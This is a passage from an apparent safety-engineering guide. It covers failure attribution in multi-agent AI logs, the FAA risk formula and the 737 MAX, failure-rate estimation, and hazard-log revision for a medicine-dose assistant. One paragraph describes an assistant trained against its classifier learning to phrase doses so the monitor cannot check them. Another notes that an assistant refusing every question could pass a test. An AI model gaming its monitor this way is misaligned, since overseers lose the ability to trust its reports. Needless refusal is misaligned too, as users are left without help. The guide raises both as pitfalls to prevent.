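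Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The best scores for finding the faulty step were 52 percent on short logs (9 steps on average) and 39 percent on long ones (29 steps on average). Claude Opus 5 named the correct agent in 67 percent of the short logs and 82 percent of the long ones. The samples are small. The percentages on the long logs fit a set of only 28, in which case 39 percent would be 11 logs. They also found that simple classifiers trained on small models' internal activity identified the faulty step more often than the models' own answers did. It is unclear whether that holds for the largest models.

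Specially trained models are another option. According to *StepFinder* (2026), a small sequence model finds the faulty step more often than language-model judges do. *ASCon* (2026) reports 82 percent accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 64 percent in identifying the faulty step, but its main test differs from Who&When, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Even a perfect score would show only that the machine agrees with the annotators. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a reader of a finished log can't distinguish an error that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the run, change the suspected step and continue. Others have begun to do this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same model many times and measures how the outcomes shift, and it also estimates the joint effect of several steps. Pakhomov and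 Nijkamp point out that this method has so far been validated only on two artificial examples. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if acting on it rescues the run, whether or not the diagnosis names the earliest cause.

For now, an analyst can use a language model to narrow a long log to a few suspect steps and then replay those. The model's verdicts are also more dependable when combined over many failures. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, although they were often wrong about individual runs.

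### Where an investigation stops

The rule of choosing the earliest error is a convention, and a different rule can attribute the same incident to a different agent. Suppose a planning agent leaves out a check for negations, a translating agent drops the "not" and a reviewing agent approves the result. Correcting any one of these errors would have saved the patient. Under Who&When's rule, the failure is attributed to the planner because its error came first. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses preset principles that separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on, and these would probably attribute the failure to the translator. For failures that no single correction would prevent, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the error whose correction helps most.

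Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long made this objection to accident investigations. Every cause has an earlier cause, so the "root cause" is often the place where investigators stopped, perhaps because they had reached something familiar or something they knew how to fix. Where they stop also determines who has to change. In the Grok case, an investigator could stop at the three lines, at the code that brought them back, at the lack of a test that would have caught them, or at a model that complied with them. The first two lead to quick repairs, which a company under pressure will find attractive. The other two require changes to testing and training.

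A company can't wait for a complete history of an accident while its assistant is still mistranslating leaflets, and a list of fifteen contributing factors may leave nobody responsible for any of them. A swap test identifies a change that reduces the failure rate, which is enough to justify making that change immediately but not to close the investigation.

So the hazard log should have room for several causes, each with its own evidence, correction and owner. For the reversed warnings, the company would enter four causes: the request for short sentences, with the results of the 500 replays; the weakness that both models may share, marked as untested; the lack of any check on negations; and the carer's inability to read the original. The record should state where the investigation stopped and why, for example because the provider would not release its training data. If the system later drops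 a "not" from a tenancy agreement under the old prompt, the next analyst will know which causes are still untested.

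## Recalculating a risk from field events: airworthiness

After finding the cause of a failure, someone must still decide how quickly to correct it. An airline that learns that a wiring fault can start a fire could repair its aircraft that night, at the next overhaul or never. To judge the urgency, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and oversees them in service, uses a formula to calculate the risk from field events and compares the result with published guidelines.

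### The reports that feed the calculation

The US rule 14 CFR 21.3 requires the company that holds a design approval to tell the FAA about certain failures, such as fires caused by faulty equipment, serious defects in the main structure and malfunctions that interfere with control of the aircraft, normally within 24 hours of determining that the failure occurred. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 also requires individuals, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, to report listed occurrences within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report on to the authority. The Regulation forbids employers to punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or serious recklessness.

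Many close calls involve no broken part, and often only the person who made the mistake knows what happened. In the United States, people can report these to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Like complaints about medical devices, these reports can't show how often an event happens.

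The FAA and the industry also pool accident records, defect reports, flight-recorder data and voluntary crew reports in a shared analysis programme. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which Congress ordered after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, counted 104 data sources in this programme. But the programme leaves out worldwide operations, and engineers sometimes wait months for data they request.

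### From a report to an airworthiness directive

Suppose airlines report that crews have put out small fires behind a cabin panel. Under the FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), one or more senior engineers sort the reports. If the danger is urgent, the FAA can order emergency action before calculating the risk. If the risk is negligible, the report stays on file in case a trend develops. Otherwise, an engineer calculates the risk.

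If the result is more than two-thirds of the guideline, the engineer presents it to a corrective action review board. The board includes at least three other engineers and people who know flight testing, manufacturing and maintenance. It can recommend an airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule that makes operators inspect, repair, restrict or ground their aircraft. If the board takes no action on a risk above the guideline, the responsible branch manager must sign a memo accepting it. After a directive, the engineer must check fleet data to see whether the correction worked, and record any new risk it introduced.

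The calculated risk is one factor in the decision. The FAA can find a condition unsafe even when the risk falls below the guideline, and the board may consider factors that the formula leaves out.

### The fleet-risk formula

The formula comes from the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, first issued in 2011. A revised version was still a draft in November 2025. Anyone using the figures below should check whether the FAA has since issued it with changes.

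For a fault that is equally likely to occur at any age of the aircraft, the formula is:

fleet risk = frequency × daily use × time × number of aircraft × conditional probability × fatal injury ratio

The frequency is how often the fault occurs per flight hour. The conditional probability is the chance that the fault, once it has occurred, leads to a particular kind of accident. The NRC also uses conditional probabilities to rate single events at nuclear plants, but the FAA multiplies its conditional probability by the number of faults it expects in the future. The fatal injury ratio is the average number of deaths per person aboard in accidents of that kind, including accidents in which nobody died. The result is measured in weighted events, so an accident that kills everyone aboard counts as one and an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5.

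In a hypothetical fleet, 500 aircraft each carry 100 people, fly 8 hours a day and have 20 years (7,300 days) of service left. A wiring fault starts one fire per million flight hours. Crews put out 99% of the fires, and each of the rest leads to an accident that kills half the people aboard.

| Quantity | Calculation (invented figures) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining flight hours | 8 × 7,300 × 500 | 29.2 million |
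| Expected fires | × 1 per million hours | 29.2 |
| Expected accidents | × 0.01 | 0.292 |
| Weighted events | × 0.5 | 0.146 |

For aircraft with fewer than 150 occupants, the guideline is 0.02 weighted events over the remaining life of the fleet. For larger aircraft it is three deaths, which is equivalent to the first guideline at 150 occupants (150 × 0.02 = 3). The hypothetical fleet's risk is seven times the guideline, so the fault probably needs a mandatory correction.

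An individual passenger's chance of dying from this fault is 5 in a billion per flight hour, well below the FAA's guideline of 1 in 10 million. The FAA calculates this risk as well as the total risk to the fleet because a small fleet can have a low total risk even when each flight is dangerous. Here the total risk is high but the risk on each flight is low.

The formula also gives a deadline. The fleet accumulates 0.00002 weighted events a day, so it reaches the guideline of 0.02 after 1,000 days. That period has to cover designing the correction, writing the directive and installing the parts. If the design takes 300 days and the directive 200, airlines could have up to 1,000 days to install the parts, because the average aircraft would get them about halfway through, after about 500. The FAA treats the deadline as a maximum and wants corrections as soon as reasonably practical. In the draft,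 it also cuts the guideline to a third when the purpose is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight, which would give the invented fleet 335 days.

The FAA asks for best estimates and tells engineers not to inflate them to be cautious, because an exaggerated risk can distract engineers from a real one. NRC staff can safely use pessimistic assumptions to dismiss an event, but those assumptions would be misleading in a system that has to rank hundreds of faults.

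### Checking the inputs against history

The engineer should also check the same inputs against the fleet's history. Suppose this fault caused two fatal accidents in the last 730 days. The fleet flew 2.92 million hours in that time, so the inputs predict about 3 fires and 0.03 fatal accidents. If the inputs were right, the chance of two or more fatal accidents would be about 1 in 2,400, so at least one input is almost certainly wrong.

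The number of reported fires helps to show which estimate is wrong. If airlines reported three fires, the estimated frequency of fires looks right and the conditional probability of an accident is wrong, because two of the three fires led to an accident. If they reported 200, the fault is far more common than the engineer thought, and the estimate that crews put out 99 fires in 100 may well be correct. But if crews rarely report fires they have put out, there could have been 200 fires even though airlines reported only three, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that crews put out fewer than 99 in 100.

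The forecast is the same in all these cases. If accidents continue at two per 730 days for 20 years, the fleet will have about 20 accidents and 10 weighted events, and it will reach the guideline in about 15 days instead of 1,000. The engineer can order urgent action at once and decide later whether to focus on the wiring or on the crews' firefighting.

The check works best after accidents have happened. Zero accidents would have been the fleet's most likely result both at the predicted rate and at a rate ten times higher. The National Academies note that comparison with operating experience is usually impossible for new designs and rare conditions, and they recommend independent review instead.

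### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down. Engineers assumed in the original safety assessment that pilots would recognise and correct an unintended activation. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

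The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares assumed pilot responses with actual ones. The NTSB found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilot responses without clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told reporters that the pilots had faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In hazard log terms, the pilots were a risk control whose effectiveness the engineers had overestimated.

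The FAA had an opportunity to correct this estimate after the first crash. According to FlightGlobal, it issued a directive on 7 November 2018 that warned of the danger from faulty sensor readings and required airlines to tell pilots how to recover, but did not mention MCAS. It completed another risk analysis on 3 December. The Columbian reports an estimate of 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if the software was not fixed. This was hundreds of times the guideline, but the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix.

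The decision looks less strange given the size of the fleet at the time. The forecast covered 4,800 aircraft, but only about 350 were flying that winter. If each of the 4,800 flew for 25 to 30 years, the forecast implied about one crash in every 8,000 to 9,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the 97 days between the analysis and the Ethiopian accident was only about 1 percent.

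That figure depends on how reliably pilots would respond. According to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. If the FAA had assumed that 10 crews in 100 would fail instead of one, it would have forecast 154 crashes, and the chance of a crash before the Ethiopian accident would have been about 1 in 10.

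Little evidence supported the 99 percent figure. The known record was two flights of the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive days. On the first, the crew recovered with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed. Nobody had shown that the directive's instructions worked amid several simultaneous alarms, though the FAA could reasonably answer that crews had since been told what to do. In its draft handbook, the FAA tells engineers to assume that a condition will keep causing accidents at the rate already seen unless circumstances indicate otherwise, and here the changed circumstance was an untested procedure.

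Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had once estimated a similar figure for a different fault. He asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly, got hugely varying answers and settled on 1 in 100. He thought the method made a qualitative judgement look quantitative.

Boeing told FlightGlobal that its actions and the FAA's were fully consistent with the analysis and the established process; if so, the process was inadequate. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, a day after a new analysis was completed. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and weak FAA oversight, problems that changing the formula would not have corrected.

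### What the National Academies wanted changed

The expert panel could not examine the MAX analysis itself, because the FAA declined to discuss it. The National Academies made 13 recommendations about the method in general. The panel thought that its definitions of risk and its basic structure were reasonable, and it objected mainly to how the FAA estimated the inputs and used the results:

- FAA engineers compared a single number with the guideline, without showing how uncertain it was.
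- They had no proper data on how reliably flight, cabin and maintenance crews perform in different situations.
- They relied on judgement to account for one cause that disables several safeguards.
- Nobody independent had to review the calculation or the decision.
- The agency had only one recognised expert in the method and no formal training programme.

The FAA has made some of these changes. Under its 2023 order, a technical adviser or a risk expert who didn't perform the analysis must review it before the board meets. Engineers must also pass what they learn about pilots' responses to the officials who certify aircraft, so those officials can correct the original assumptions. But the FAA only says that engineers "should" study how the result changes when an uncertain input does, and under the order only "must" creates a requirement.

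The FAA and the panel still differ on how to vary the inputs. The FAA advises varying one or two at a time, because setting them all to their worst values gives an unrealistic answer. The panel wanted a range that reflects all the important uncertainties together. An engineer can produce one without assuming the worst everywhere by giving each input a probability distribution and calculating the risk many times with values drawn from those distributions. The panel's approach is better when there is enough money and staff for it, because two moderately wrong inputs can distort the risk estimate as much as one very wrong input.

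### Estimating a rate from few events

Engineers often have to estimate a failure rate from one failure or none. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 translations by the assistant that sometimes reverses medical warnings and find no reversals. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, they would have about a 5 percent chance of finding none, so they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. After no failures in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the calculation for the hoist's cold lifts, solved for the failure rate instead of the number of lifts.

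At a million translations a month, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 reversed warnings a month, and the clean test can't rule that out. The bound also assumes that reviewers would notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

The FAA suggests 0.693/n for the same situation. At this rate, there is an even chance of seeing no failures in n hours or flights. Because it is about a quarter of the 95 percent bound, it suits a system that ranks risks by best estimate but would be a poor basis for telling the public that a product is safe.

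An engineer can use Bayesian updating to combine earlier knowledge with new events. She expresses the earlier knowledge as a number of events over an amount of exposure, then adds the new record. Suppose an older aircraft with similar wiring had 2 fires in 4 million flight hours, and the new one has had 3 in its first million. The combined record is 5 fires in 5 million hours, or 1 per million. The new aircraft's record alone would suggest 3 per million, but that estimate is based on very little flying.

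If the older record is a fair guide, there is a 90 percent probability that the true rate is between about 0.4 and 1.8 fires per million hours. In the worked case, this gives a fleet risk between 0.06 and 0.27 weighted events. Both ends are above 0.02, so this uncertainty doesn't change the decision to correct the fault. It does affect the deadline, because the fleet could reach the guideline in anywhere from about 550 to 2,500 days, rather than the single estimate of 1,000 days.

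The result depends on how much weight the engineer gives the earlier estimate. If she treats the FAA's figure for MAX crews as equal to observing 100 crews with one failure, adding the Ethiopian crew gives 2 failures in 101, or about 2 percent. If she treats it as equal to observing only five crews, with an expected 0.05 failures, adding the Ethiopian crew gives 1.05 failures in 6, or 17.5 percent. A figure based on a few pilots' opinions deserves the smaller weight. She should choose the weight before the next event, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that leaves the estimate nearly unchanged.

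### Does a rate survive an update?

The FAA's formula for faults that don't depend on age assumes that mechanics replace a failed part with a similar one that fails at the same rate. A software update breaks this assumption, because every copy changes at once. The new version may fix the old fault and introduce another.

The US Department of Defense goes further. Section 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E rules out using historical data to estimate software failure probabilities, even when the software hasn't been updated. Engineers instead rate each software function by how severe an accident it could contribute to and how much control it has over the hazard. The higher the rating, the more thoroughly they have to analyse and test the software. The rule against historical data makes some sense because software doesn't wear out. A fault is there from the first day and appears only when the right conditions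 occur. For example, the Patriot's performance in short deployments didn't predict its performance in longer ones.

One reply is that engineers can measure how often the conditions occur. For design errors present in every aircraft, the FAA uses the frequency of another event on the path to the accident. For MCAS, that would be the frequency of faulty sensor readings, and the conditional probability would cover what the software and the crew did next. The Department's ratings also can't replace a number when someone has to decide whether a fleet may fly for another month, because they describe how carefully engineers should work, not how often the software fails. The National Academies want the FAA to use similar ratings as evidence within its risk calculations, which is sensible as long as nobody mistakes careful development for a measured failure rate.

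The same separation helps after an update to a language model. Suppose users translate 20,000 hospital leaflets a month, and reviewers found 5 reversed warnings in 5,000 translations by the old model, which implies about 20 a month. When the provider replaces the model, the number of leaflets probably stays about the same, at least at first, but the probability of a reversed warning given a translation may change. The company therefore has to estimate that probability again by running stored leaflets through the new model.

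If the new model translates 2,000 leaflets without a reversal, the 3/n bound is 1.5 in 1,000, or up to 30 reversed warnings a month. The clean test therefore doesn't show that the new model is better than the old one. Bayesian updating gives a lower figure, which depends on how relevant the old record is. If the company counts the old record in full, the combined record is 5 failures in 7,000 leaflets, or about 14 a month. If it counts the old record at a tenth of its size, the combined record is 0.5 failures in 2,500, or 4 a month.

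A company can base this weight on its own history. The old record deserves a lot of weight if the failure rate barely moved over the last ten updates, and much less if it jumped after two of them. Stored leaflets also can't reveal a failure on inputs that nobody stored, just as Waymo's long driving record didn't reveal the school bus fault.

Frequent model updates make it hard to show that an error is rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 translations reverses a warning, reviewers need to check about 30,000 in a row without finding a reversal. At 20,000 leaflets a month, that means checking every translation for six weeks. A company whose provider replaces the model every month would have to combine results from several versions and justify treating them as one system.

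## Revising the hazard log and writing new requirements

When an investigation ends, the hazard log still contains the old prediction. Someone has to decide which entries the finding contradicts and which requirements and tests depended on them. The person who accepted the risk may also have to decide whether to accept it again.

Suppose a company runs a language model that answers questions about medicine doses and side effects. In its hazard log, the company estimated that the model would give a wrong dose in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The model then held 400,000 conversations in four months. A classifier flagged suspicious answers, and pharmacists confirmed that 12 of them contained wrong doses.

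### From a finding to a change

| Finding (invented example) | Log fields to reopen | Requirements and tests | Risk acceptance | Reason to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hazard (the assistant reveals one user's medicines to another) | A new row with every field | Write a requirement and a test | Decide on the new row and on the overall risk | Why no existing row covers this harm |
| New cause (photographed foreign labels) | Causes, controls, estimate | Check that each requirement covers the cause, and add it to the tests | Decide again if the risk rises or a control misses the cause | Evidence linking the cause to the cases |
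| Wrong estimate (3 in 100,000 instead of 1) | Probability or severity, residual risk | Recheck pass marks based on the old figure | Decide again, whether the risk rose or fell | Events, exposure, interval and how the company found the cases |
| Failed control (a dose check lets unknown brands through) | Controls, evidence, residual risk | Repair or replace the control, and test it in the conditions where it failed | Decide again at once | How it failed and which other rows rely on it |
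| Changed context (hospital wards start using the assistant) | Assumptions about users, estimate | Review every requirement that relied on the old context | Decide again for the new users | What changed, when, and the evidence |
| No change (pharmacists find that a disputed dose was correct) | None; add the event to the row's history | None | Stands | Who decided, why the entry still holds, and what would reopen it |

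One investigation can lead to several of these changes. Nine of the 12 wrong doses followed a photograph of a foreign label. In six of the nine, the assistant overlooked a decimal comma, so 2,5 mg became 25 mg. In the other three, it mistook the daily total for a single dose. The company had added photo uploads after writing the row, so photographed labels were a new cause.

One of the company's controls also failed. A program was supposed to check every dose against a medicines reference, but the reference lacked many foreign brands, and the program let an answer through when it found no entry. If the engineers recorded only the new cause, they might not notice that the hazard log's row on dangerous drug combinations relies on the same program.

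The log's estimate was also too low. Twelve cases in 400,000 conversations is a rate of 3 per 100,000, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.6 to 5.2 per 100,000. At the rate in the log, the company should have expected four cases, and the chance of 12 or more would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be even higher, because the pharmacists saw only the answers that the classifier flagged.

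The company should also record separate error rates for conversations that involved photographed foreign labels and for all others. The assistant gave a wrong dose in 9 of the 6,000 conversations with photographed foreign labels, or 150 per 100,000. It made three errors in the other 394,000 conversations, or about 0.8 per 100,000, which is close to the original estimate made before the photo feature was added. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for responding to incidents with frontier AI models, distinguishes risks that developers miss before release from risks that arise when they improve a model already in use. The photo feature created a risk of the second kind, so the company should have reopened the row when it launched the feature.

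### The restriction, the row and the requirement

A proper correction will take weeks, so the company first writes an interim restriction:

> From 3 July, the assistant must not state a dose based on a photographed label in a language other than English. It must tell the user to ask a pharmacist, and it must direct anyone who has taken the medicine and feels unwell to emergency services. The medical director will review this restriction on 1 September. It stays in force until she lifts it in writing.

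The last sentence is there because corrections often run late. If the restriction simply expired on 1 September, users could get the faulty feature back before anyone had repaired it.

The remaining causes produced 3 cases in 400,000 conversations, so the best estimate of the rate under the restriction is below the rate that the medical director originally accepted. But with so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 2.2 in 100,000. The restriction also denies answers to people asking about foreign labels, although the company knows of errors in only nine of those 6,000 conversations, and someone who no longer gets an answer may guess. Some users will type in the figures from the label and get a dose anyway, so the company should count how often this happens.

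The engineers then revise the row.

| Field | Before (invented) | After (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant states a wrong dose | Unchanged |
| Causes | Misunderstood question; outdated reference entry | Adds misread strength, unit or timing on a photographed label |
| Estimate | 1 in 100,000 conversations | 3 in 100,000 (1.6 to 5.2); 150 in 100,000 with photographed foreign labels |
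| Controls | Dose check against the reference; advice to ask a pharmacist | Adds the interim restriction; dose check marked as failed when the reference has no entry |
| Evidence | 5,000 typed questions | Adds 12 confirmed cases and the investigation report |
| Residual risk | Accepted by the medical director | Accepted again, with the restriction in force, until 1 September |

Next comes the safety requirement for the permanent correction:

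> When a user supplies a photograph of a medicine label, the assistant may state a dose only if it has matched the active ingredient, strength and unit to an entry in the medicines reference, and the user has confirmed the strength printed on the label. Otherwise it must refer the user to a pharmacist.

The requirement isn't limited to commas or foreign languages, because the assistant could also misread a crumpled English label. Confirmation is a weak control by itself, since many people tap "yes" without looking, so the match with the reference has to work even when users don't check.

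For the test, pharmacists collect photographs of 3,000 different labels in 20 languages and write down the right answer for each. Some of the labels are blurred, and some belong to medicines that the reference doesn't contain. The assistant passes if it never states a wrong dose, declines every medicine without an entry, and answers at least 80 percent of the legible labels for medicines with one. Without the last condition, an assistant that refused every question would pass. In a tenth of the trials, the tester confirms the strength without checking it. The engineers also run the nine original labels but count those results separately because they had seen those labels while building the correction.

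### What the test can't confirm

If the assistant gives no wrong doses in 3,000 trials, the 3/n rule used for rare failures in aviation shows with 95 percent confidence only that its wrong-dose rate is below 1 in 1,000. That limit is 100 times the rate in the original log. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations would take about 300,000 trials without an error, or 10,000 hours of work if a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer. Even if the assistant's true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, it would have a 95 percent chance of failing this test by making at least one error.

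Testing only photographed labels is more efficient, because most of the errors involved them. If the correction had changed nothing, the assistant would have made four or five errors on the 3,000 labels, with about a 1 percent chance of making none. The absence of errors is therefore good evidence that the correction helps. But the true error rate on such labels could still be nearly 1 in 1,000. Because these labels appear in 1.5 percent of conversations, that rate would cause up to 1.5 wrong doses per 100,000 conversations, more than the company had originally accepted from all causes together. Reducing that upper limit to 0.2 would take about 22,500 different labels with no errors. Running the same few labels thousands of times would reveal little about labels the company hasn't collected.

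The company therefore has to confirm that the correction works in use. After the medical director lifts the restriction, users will submit about 1,500 photographed foreign labels a month. If the correction had no effect, pharmacists should confirm about seven wrong doses from these labels in three months, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 850. The company decides beforehand that two confirmed cases within three months will bring the restriction back. If the correction has failed completely, the restriction will almost certainly return. If it has removed nine errors in ten, there is still about a 15 percent chance that the restriction returns unnecessarily, which is acceptable when the alternative is a tenfold overdose.

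### Four recurring mistakes

A company can fix a reported error without fixing others of the same class. The quickest repair for the medicine assistant would be to instruct it to read "2,5" as two and a half. That would probably prevent six of the nine errors, but not the three in which the assistant confused a daily total with a single dose. It also wouldn't help with a syrup whose strength is given per 5 ml. Before writing a requirement, the engineers should describe the class of error broadly enough to cover cases nobody has reported yet, then collect a few such cases and test the assistant on them.

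New requirements can also conflict with old ones. Suppose an existing requirement says that the assistant must answer questions about a possible overdose immediately, without asking questions first. A parent sends a photograph of a bottle and writes that a toddler has drunk from it. The new requirement makes the assistant ask the parent to confirm the strength, which the old one forbids. The company needs to decide which has priority, and here the assistant should skip the question, state no dose and direct the parent to emergency services. Engineers can find many such conflicts by listing the requirements that apply to the same situation and rerunning every old test after adding a new rule. The old tests should be broad, because Anthropic's instruction limiting the length of Claude's answers passed weeks of testing and still made Claude's code worse.

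A row marked "monitor" can stay that way for years, because often nobody sets a date or an event that will reopen the decision. The company needs both a trigger, such as two confirmed cases, and a fixed review date. The trigger works only if the monitor is running and people still use the feature, and the review will show whether either has stopped.

The least obvious mistake is to train the assistant against the monitor that found the problem. The company's classifier recognises wrong doses mainly by comparing milligrams with a reference. If engineers train the assistant until the classifier stops flagging it, the assistant may learn to state doses correctly, or it may learn to write "two spoonfuls", which the classifier can't check. Flags fall in both cases, so the company loses its best way of telling which one happened.

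It is safer to train on correct answers written by pharmacists and to keep the classifier's verdicts out of training. The company also needs a check that doesn't depend on the classifier. Wrong doses are too rare for a random sample of all conversations to help. But before the correction, 2,000 conversations about photographed foreign labels would have contained about three wrong doses, so sampling those conversations is worthwhile.

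### Setting triggers in advance

MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that helps with choosing triggers. Analysts using STPA treat an accident as a failure of control. They identify the losses to prevent, map which people and machines control what, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. For example, a controller might act when it should not, fail to act, act at the wrong time or stop too soon. The analysts then work out what could lead to each unsafe action. For the medicine assistant, the main control action is stating a dose.

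Analysts rely on assumptions whenever they decide that a path to an accident is blocked or improbable. Leveson proposes writing these assumptions down and using them as leading indicators. The company would design the product to keep each assumption true, prepare a response in case the assumption fails, and check during use that it still holds.

| Assumption (invented) | What the company checks | Trigger | Prepared response |
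|---|---|---|---|
| Users type the name of the medicine | Share of conversations with a photograph | Above 0.5% | Review the row within two weeks |
| The reference covers the medicines people ask about | Share of questions with no matching entry | Above 1% | State no dose without a match |
| The assistant gives a wrong dose in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations | Cases confirmed by pharmacists | 6 in 300,000 conversations | Restrict the affected use and decide again on the risk |
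| The model is the one the company tested | Version reported by the provider | Any change | Repeat the tests before switching |

The checks on photographs and missing entries could have warned the company before the assistant gave anyone a wrong dose. Safety performance indicators in a driverless car's safety case are similar, but engineers attach each one to a claim. Engineers who work from assumptions can also monitor conditions that nobody thought to turn into a claim.

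The trigger of 6 cases in 300,000 conversations is a compromise, since a lower trigger would detect more real increases but cause more needless reviews. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, six or more cases will occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. If the rate is 3 in 100,000, six or more will occur about 88 percent of the time.

Assumptions, like claims, can be checked only if someone writes them down. Analysts who had only ever seen typed questions might never have recorded the assumption that users type. An outsider can help find such assumptions by asking what would have to change for a row in the hazard log to be wrong, but will probably miss some.

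A dynamic safety case applies the same idea to the whole safety argument. The company links its claims to current data, so the person responsible for a claim learns that it is in doubt when an indicator crosses its threshold. Feakins and colleagues object to safety arguments that concentrate on the moment of release, and they also reject a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made.

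Live data doesn't remove that danger, because a person still has to revise the argument. An automatic feed could have updated the medicine assistant's recorded error rate from 1 to 3 in 100,000, but it could not have added photographed labels as a cause or detected that the dose check let unknown brands through.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The 12 confirmed cases rebut the claim that wrong doses occur at most once in 100,000 conversations. The launch of photo uploads only undercut it, because the company's evidence came from typed questions. Under a good review rule, undercutting evidence is also a reason to reopen a claim, because waiting for rebutting evidence means waiting until the assistant has given people wrong doses.

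For the most capable models, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends "continuous deployment review", in which developers keep reassessing safety with evaluations and monitoring, and can adjust or end a deployment at any time. This flexibility is useful, but a company that hasn't decided what would trigger an intervention can always postpone it.

### What frontier developers commit to

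Frontier safety frameworks are AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies, as they stood in October 2025, against 65 criteria. Two of the criteria cover whether a company has a process for finding new risks that appear after release, and whether finding one triggers further risk modelling and scenario analysis, which is the equivalent of reopening the hazard log.

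| Company | Looks for new risks after release | Feeds them back into its risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | 10% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

A score of 10 percent means the company barely acknowledges the matter, and 75 percent means it covers the matter well with minor gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall scores, 34 and 33 percent, but did poorly on the feedback criterion. That criterion carries only about 0.6 percent of the total weight, so a company's overall score is almost no indication of whether it learns from deployment.

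Meta scored highest because it allows for "entirely new risk domains" and commits to designing new assessments when its work with experts identifies new threats. But its process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. Google DeepMind says its safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which leaves the company free to decide what is necessary. Amazon says its thresholds and evaluations should account for "evolving (and potentially new) threats", but it describes no process for adding such threats to its risk models.

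Some companies had useful parts of a review system. NVIDIA keeps a repository of potential hazards, which resembles a hazard log. Microsoft commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, and Naver every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. For models that need its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic required staff to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still acceptable, and to review performance at reasonable intervals. This comes close to an assumption-based indicator. But repeated tests for known dangers won't necessarily reveal a new one, and no company scored above 10 percent on setting measurable thresholds for its misuse safeguards.

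These scores measure what companies promise, and what they do could be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues didn't judge whether the promised processes were well designed, and they accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about individual scores. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework.

Developers have a reason to concentrate on the period before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that frameworks must prepare for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". Stelling and colleagues agree that a catastrophe could be irreversible, leaving nobody the chance to learn from it. Cohere, by contrast, concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" and calls the research on catastrophic capabilities immature. That view should make it especially keen to learn from deployment, yet it scored zero for feeding new risks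 back into its risk models. Even a company that worries mostly about catastrophes will see smaller surprises first, and those can show which of its assumptions are wrong.

Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so the evaluation doesn't cover the current version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says it has been improving its ASL-3 safeguards since activating them in May 2025, which suggests that it revises controls on models already in use. The new policy also introduces Risk Reports and Roadmaps. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI hopes that other companies will adopt both, but worries that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A Risk Report would be a natural place to record a risk found after release.

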